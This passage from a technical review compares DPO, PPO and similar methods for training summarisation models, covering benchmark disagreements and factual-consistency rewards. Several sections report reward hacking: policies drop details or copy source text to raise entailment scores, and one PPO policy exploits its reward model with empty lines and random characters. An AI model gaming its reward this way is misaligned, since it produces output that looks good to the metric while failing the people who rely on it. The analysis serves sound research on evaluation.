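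Tang and colleagues compared the exponential and logistic curves on TL;DR at many values of β and found that the two curves' best results were similar. A comparison at a single β can't show whether one curve is better or just suits that β. The β value of 0.5 came from Rafailov and colleagues, who hardly tuned it for DPO.

### Why the rankings disagree

The four studies differ in almost everything except the dataset:

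| Study | Starting model | Pairs used for DPO | Judge | Opponent | Temperature when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9B | Human comparisons | GPT-4 | Reference summaries | 0 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2B | New samples | Gemma, 2B and 7B | SFT model | Not reported |
| Xu, Ye and colleagues | Pythia, 1B | Human comparisons | GPT-4o-mini | The other methods | 0.25 to 1 |
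| Kim and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | Human comparisons | GPT-4 | Preferred summaries and SFT model | Mainly 0.25 |

Tuning is probably the largest source of disagreement. IPO's results ranged from joint second place to losing almost every comparison, even though the loss was meant to be the same. Researchers who propose a new method also have reason to tune it more carefully than its rivals. The benchmark by Spangher and colleagues avoids that bias because it introduced none of the 18 methods it tested, but 27 settings may be enough for a simple method and too few for PPO. They acknowledge that focusing on one method might give better results than their broad survey.

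Online training may explain part of DPO's improvement relative to PPO between 2024 and 2025, but the model, the reward model and the judge also changed. When Noukhovitch and colleagues gave online DPO and PPO the same reward model and fresh samples, PPO did better. Online data therefore can't explain all of DPO's 11-point lead in the benchmark, and PPO's poor result there may account for much of it.

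A win rate depends on the baseline the policy is compared with. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the same DPO policy won 47% of its comparisons with the preferred human-labelled summaries and 63% of those with the SFT model. A reader who saw only the first figure might think that DPO had failed. Win rates from two papers are comparable only if the baseline is the same, and each paper uses a different SFT model.

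The judge's instructions also affect the results. Xu, Ye and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to favour the shorter summary as long as it was clear and kept the main idea. This instruction was meant to counter the judge's bias towards long answers, but it penalises any policy that has learned to write more. Their limit of 128 tokens, more than twice the 53 allowed in Huang and colleagues' PPO reproduction, also let policies write longer summaries, which could then be penalised. In the original comparison of DPO and PPO, a similar change to the prompt reversed GPT-4's preference between them.

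None of the four studies adjusts the win rates in its TL;DR tables for length. On the dialogue dataset, Ahmadian and colleagues found that DPO's answers averaged 104 tokens and won 62% of their comparisons, while PPO's averaged 16.5 tokens and won 32%. Length differences on TL;DR are likely to be smaller because the summaries are short to begin with, but preference training lengthens them by amounts that depend on the method and on β.

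Sampling temperature affects DPO and PPO differently. Xu, Ye and colleagues found that DPO improved as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25, while PPO got worse. They suggest that this is because PPO had trained on samples drawn at temperature 1. In contrast, Rafailov and colleagues had found that PPO did best at temperature 0. A test at a single temperature can therefore favour either method, depending on how the PPO policy was trained.

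## Training for factual consistency

In the TL;DR benchmarks, a judge chooses the better summary overall, and may choose a fluent, detailed one that makes a claim the post doesn't support. Factual consistency is a narrower aim that requires every claim in the summary to follow from the source. Researchers have trained for it with both reinforcement learning and DPO, mostly using automatic scores instead of human preferences, but have rarely compared the two methods directly.

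### Scoring a summary against its source

Many factuality scores use an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Early versions compared the whole document with the summary and often performed poorly, according to Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. Newer ones compare smaller pieces. AlignScore splits both texts into chunks, finds the part of the document that best supports each part of the summary, and averages the results:

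$$\text{AlignScore}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\; \max_{d \in D}\; a(s,d)$$

S and D are the chunks of the summary and the document, and a(s,d) is the model's estimate of how well d supports s. Suppose an article reports only that the council approved the bridge, and the summary reads "The council approved the bridge. Work will start in May." If the two sentences get 0.95 and 0.15, the summary scores their average, 0.55. Deleting the second sentence raises the score to 0.95. Deleting a true sentence can also raise the score if the model gives it a low score, so a policy can score well by writing less.

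SBERTScore uses the same formula but replaces entailment with the similarity between sentence embeddings. It takes little compute but may miss a contradiction between two sentences on the same topic. Question-answering methods generate questions from the summary, answer them from the document and check whether the answers agree. They can show which words are wrong, but they need several models and take longer. FineSurE has a language model check each summary sentence and reports the share of sentences without factual errors.

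Reinforcement learning can use any of these scores as its reward. For DPO, researchers label the higher-scoring of two summaries as preferred, which lets them combine metrics with different scales.

### Whether human preferences reward accuracy

Training on human comparisons can lower these scores. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-J's AlignScore on TL;DR was 89.2 out of 100 after SFT, 88.1 after DPO and 83.1 after PPO. Ye and colleagues found that PPO lowered BART's score from 84.9 to 73.1, but lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score only from 91.4 to 90.2.

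These figures don't show that PPO harms accuracy more than DPO does. Choi and colleagues took their PPO policy from a public release but trained the DPO policy themselves, updating only a small set of added weights, so the PPO policy may simply have moved further from the SFT model.

It is also unclear whether a reader would find the summaries less accurate. In Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 experiments, labellers rated PPO summaries as more accurate than the SFT model's. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) ran OpenAI's released PPO summaries through an entailment classifier, which judged 94.6% of them to be supported. That was about the same as the 94.1% for the paper's own SFT model, even though the PPO summaries were about a third longer.

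### Entailment as a reward

Roit and colleagues trained T5 policies on XSum, where the reference summaries are a poor guide to accuracy. Earlier research had found that only about 20% of them follow from the article. Their reward for a finished summary is

$$R(x,y) = (1-w)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x,y) \;-\; w \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Dividing by 1 − w gives PPO's penalised reward with β = w/(1 − w). The experiments used w = 0.1 and w = 0.2, which correspond to β of 0.11 and 0.25. The reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability, so raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 before weighting, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on summaries that the classifier firmly rejects.

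The algorithm is a close relative of PPO, with a value network and a KL penalty. The policy and the classifier each have 11 billion parameters. Three raters read each of 100 summaries per system and answered yes or no to questions about its qualities:

| Summaries | Supported, classifier | Supported, raters | Salient, raters | Concise, raters | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64% | 27% | 62% | 35% | 21.7 |
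| SFT, supported references only | 75% | 31% | 61% | 34% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 71% | 45% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, w = 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 78% | 61% | 17.7 |
| XSum references | – | 24% | 63% | 30% | – |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries accepted rose by 31 points for the classifier and 29 for the raters, so most of the improvement was real. But the raters were much stricter throughout and still rejected over 40% of the summaries. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found that 28 added a small detail, such as a name, number, place or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these. The policy had become more accurate in ways the classifier could detect, but the reward did not penalise errors the classifier missed.

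The main drawback was a loss of detail. Roit and colleagues studied 60 cases in which a summary's entailment label changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, such as a place or the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had chosen a broader phrase, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Readers didn't seem to mind, since they found the shorter summaries more salient as well as more concise. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8, but this matters little when the reference summaries are so often unsupported.

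A policy with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings, relied much more on this shortcut and learned to write summaries half as long as the references. Summaries from the policies with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed only slightly in length.

On TL;DR, training with an entailment reward raised the share of supported summaries from 94.1% to 99.4%. The OpenAI policy, trained with a reward based on human preferences, scored 94.6%, so the difference between the two reflects the choice of reward more than the choice of algorithm. The same classifier supplied the reward and scored the results, although a separate question-answering metric ranked the models in the same order. The study did not include DPO, BRIO or SLiC.

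### Pairs from two ways of decoding

Choi and colleagues built preference pairs without human annotators or metrics. Beam search tends to produce more faithful summaries than random sampling, so their method, model-based preference optimisation (MPO), labels the beam search summary as preferred and a sampled one as rejected. It then trains on these pairs with DPO's loss. The table gives results for GPT-J on TL;DR. FactCC is another entailment-based score.

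| Training | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.2 | 64.2 | 26.7 |
| PPO, human comparisons | 83.1 | 54.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, human comparisons | 88.1 | 61.7 | 27.2 |
| Imitating beam search summaries | 89.9 | 76.6 | 24.4 |
| MPO | 91.6 | 72.1 | 26.1 |

The gains are modest, and MPO beats simple imitation on only one of the two metrics. For GPT-J, the rejected summaries came from sampling at a temperature of 5, which produces nearly random text with an average AlignScore of about 25. The policy could therefore distinguish them from the preferred summaries without learning anything about subtle factual errors.

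Choi and colleagues used AlignScore to choose 100 cases for human evaluation. In 50 of them, only MPO's summary passed a threshold, and in the other 50, only the summary from DPO trained on human comparisons did. People preferred MPO's summary in 51 cases, but because the cases were chosen this way, that result gives almost no evidence about which policy is better. People agreed with AlignScore in 69 cases, which suggests that it tracks human judgement moderately well. On a much larger sample, GPT-3.5 preferred MPO's summaries 47% of the time with beam search and 50% with greedy decoding.

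Repeating MPO for three rounds made the policy's summaries more faithful, but also made them copy more of the post's wording. In one example, the summary from the last round is nearly the same as the post's title. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, but it defeats the purpose of abstractive summarisation.

The method also fails if the two summaries are too alike. When the rejected summaries came from greedy decoding, GPT-J's AlignScore fell to 52.0 and its ROUGE-L to 0.9. This may be partly because training on similar pairs can make the preferred text less probable, as Razin and colleagues had shown. Another explanation is that many labels were wrong, since the beam search summary is not always the more accurate of two similar ones.

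### Pairs from several imperfect metrics

Ye and colleagues tested better labels on such pairs. They paired the two most probable beam search summaries, or the most probable one with the greedy one, so that the summaries differed in few words. They scored each summary with SBERTScore and with SummaC, an entailment metric that compares individual sentences, and kept only the pairs on which the metrics agreed. This filter removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and they used the rest for DPO training.

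When BART was trained on pairs of beam search and greedy summaries from XSum, its AlignScore was 36.3 with MPO's labels and 86.1 with the filtered metric labels. Similar pairs can therefore work well with DPO if the labels are good enough. The next table shows AlignScore for four models, using the better of the two kinds of pair for each method. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the new summaries to the starting model's, based on 500 documents per dataset.

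| Dataset and model | Starting model | MPO | DPO, filtered metric labels | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 | 51% |
| XSum, GPT-J | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 44% |
| XSum, Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 42% |
| XSum, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 39% |
| TL;DR, BART | 84.9 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 47% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 47% |
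| TL;DR, Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 43% |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 41% |

AlignScore rose in every case, most of all for BART, the smallest and oldest model. But GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer the starting model's summaries, even though it was told to choose the more faithful one if both were poor. It also preferred PPO's summaries on TL;DR about 60% of the time. Its explanations mostly cited the greater detail in the summaries it chose. As with the entailment reward, the policies had lowered their risk of error partly by including less information.

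The agreement filter helped in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and type of pair. It slightly lowered AlignScore in all four combinations that used BART or GPT-J on TL;DR, perhaps because the metrics were already reliable enough there and the filter mainly removed useful data.

The improvement in accuracy is harder to judge. AlignScore was not one of the training metrics, but it relies on entailment, as SummaC does, so the two may miss the same errors. GPT-4o-mini found fewer errors of most types in summaries generated after training. Ye and colleagues did not have people check the summaries for accuracy, so they have no human ratings comparable to those from the entailment experiments.

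In early experiments, they had also tried reinforcement learning with the metric scores as rewards, but models often lost their ability to summarise unless both the policy and the metric's model were large. DPO never caused this in their tests, even with BART. Roit and colleagues' trouble with their smallest policy is consistent with these results, but neither study reports a controlled comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning.

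### DPO and PPO with the same factual feedback

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* offers such a comparison. The researchers had 13 models summarise documents from seven sources, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then used the FineSurE method to score each summary for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Completeness is the share of key facts from the reference that appear in the summary, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

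A preferred summary had to average at least 80% across the three scores, and the rejected one had to score at least 20 points lower. This gave 92,000 pairs. All the policies in the table started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and FineSurE evaluated them on 1,400 new documents:

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Imitating human references | 77.4% | 49.6% | 66.6% |
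| Imitating the best of the 13 summaries | 89.4% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Imitating the most faithful summary | 90.3% | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| PPO | 84.2% | 55.8% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 80.9% | 59.3% | 78.8% |
| DPO | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

(KTO learns from individual summaries labelled as good or bad instead of from pairs.)

DPO improved all three scores, while PPO lowered them. PPO trained for five times as many steps, so a lack of training doesn't explain its failure. The researchers attribute it to PPO's reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model whose scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the larger judge's. DPO used the larger judge's labels directly. The result supports using DPO to learn from a fixed set of judgements, but PPO may also have been badly tuned, since it ended up worse than its starting model. The study didn't test PPO with the larger judge as its reward.

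Label quality mattered as much as the algorithm. With the same loss and number of pairs, DPO's faithfulness was 83.6% when an 8-billion-parameter judge gave each summary a single overall score, 87.8% when the 70-billion-parameter judge did the same, and 93.1% when the larger judge checked every sentence. This 9.5-point range is slightly wider than the gap between DPO and PPO.

Human annotators confirmed DPO's improvement on 70 documents. They judged 98.0% of its sentences faithful, compared with 90.2% for the starting model, and found its summaries more complete and concise. This is good evidence that the policy learned more than how to score well on FineSurE. The annotators did not assess PPO or the imitation-trained models.

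DPO also kept its summaries about as abstractive as before, while every form of imitation led to more copying from the source. When the researchers instead chose pairs by faithfulness alone, DPO reached 94.2% and completeness fell by only 0.6 points from the starting model. Choosing pairs by conciseness alone lowered completeness by 9 points. Accuracy can therefore improve without much loss of coverage, at least when the judge checks individual sentences.

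Ranking losses have had no comparable test. The BRIDO experiments also aimed to reduce invented details but did not include DPO or PPO. SLiC-HF's human study included factuality ratings, but the method trains models on overall preferences.

### Legal, clinical and dialogue summaries

An expert's ranking of legal summaries gives a different order. Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025), in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, trained models to summarise rulings of Iceland's supreme court. They used the same preference pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. An attorney then ranked five summaries of each of 25 rulings, where 1 is best:

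| Model | ROUGE-1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 (1.3B), PPO | 26.9 | 2.20 |
| GPT-SW3 (1.3B), SFT | 28.3 | 2.36 |
| Llama 2 (7B), DPO | 31.4 | 3.24 |
| Llama 2 (7B), SFT | 30.6 | 3.52 |
| GPT-SW3 (1.3B), DPO | 33.8 | 3.68 |

DPO gave GPT-SW3 the highest ROUGE score but the worst mean rank from the attorney. If the attorney had ranked the summaries at random, the mean ranks of two models would usually differ by less than 0.9. The gap between DPO and PPO is well above that, but the gap between PPO and SFT is far below it. The rankings are therefore fairly clear evidence that DPO made this model's summaries worse, but weak evidence that PPO made them better.

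Harðarson and colleagues' choice of settings may explain the result. They used ROUGE to decide how long to train with DPO, which could favour a policy that imitates the wording of court summaries without getting the law right. In the first PPO runs, the policy exploited the reward model by producing empty lines and random characters. Rescaling the rewards stabilised training but left it slow, so the final policy may have differed little from the SFT model.

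The attorney also scored the summaries for legal quality and for their Icelandic. Harðarson and colleagues conclude that preference training can improve legal accuracy but does not similarly improve the language. With one main judge and 25 rulings, the study is too small to settle which method suits legal text. *ReGal* (2025) applies PPO to summaries of Indian court judgments, but it uses no other preference method, so it cannot help rank them.

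The clinical studies also test one method each. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to write clinical notes, with a reward that checks individual claims. It reports that the trained model's notes are more complete and better grounded than those of the starting model. An independent evaluation with GPT-5 favoured the GRPO notes for completeness and brevity but found little difference in factuality. The factual gain may therefore be partly specific to what the reward measures, or too small for GPT-5 to detect.

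In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), DPO improved the accuracy and completeness of a Mistral model's nursing notes for heart failure patients. Before training, the model scored only 65.2 for accuracy, and even after DPO its notes remained well behind those that GPT produced with expert references. Writing a nursing note is a somewhat different task from summarising a document.

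*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train summarisation of conversations between several people, with a reward that combines ROUGE, BERTScore, length and a language model's assessment. The length term favours summaries about as long as the reference, which should discourage a policy from avoiding errors by omitting details. Faithfulness makes up only 20% of the language model's assessment, or about 7% of the total reward if all its parts are on the same scale.

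Mei and colleagues report ROUGE and BERTScore results similar to those of strong baselines, with clear gains in faithfulness on SAMSum. They measured faithfulness by splitting each summary into claims and checking them with a separate hallucination detector, which is a better test than reusing the reward. They measured overall preference with a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of human readers. They also taught the model to reason through the conversation before GRPO, so the gains over ordinary fine-tuning cannot be credited to GRPO alone.
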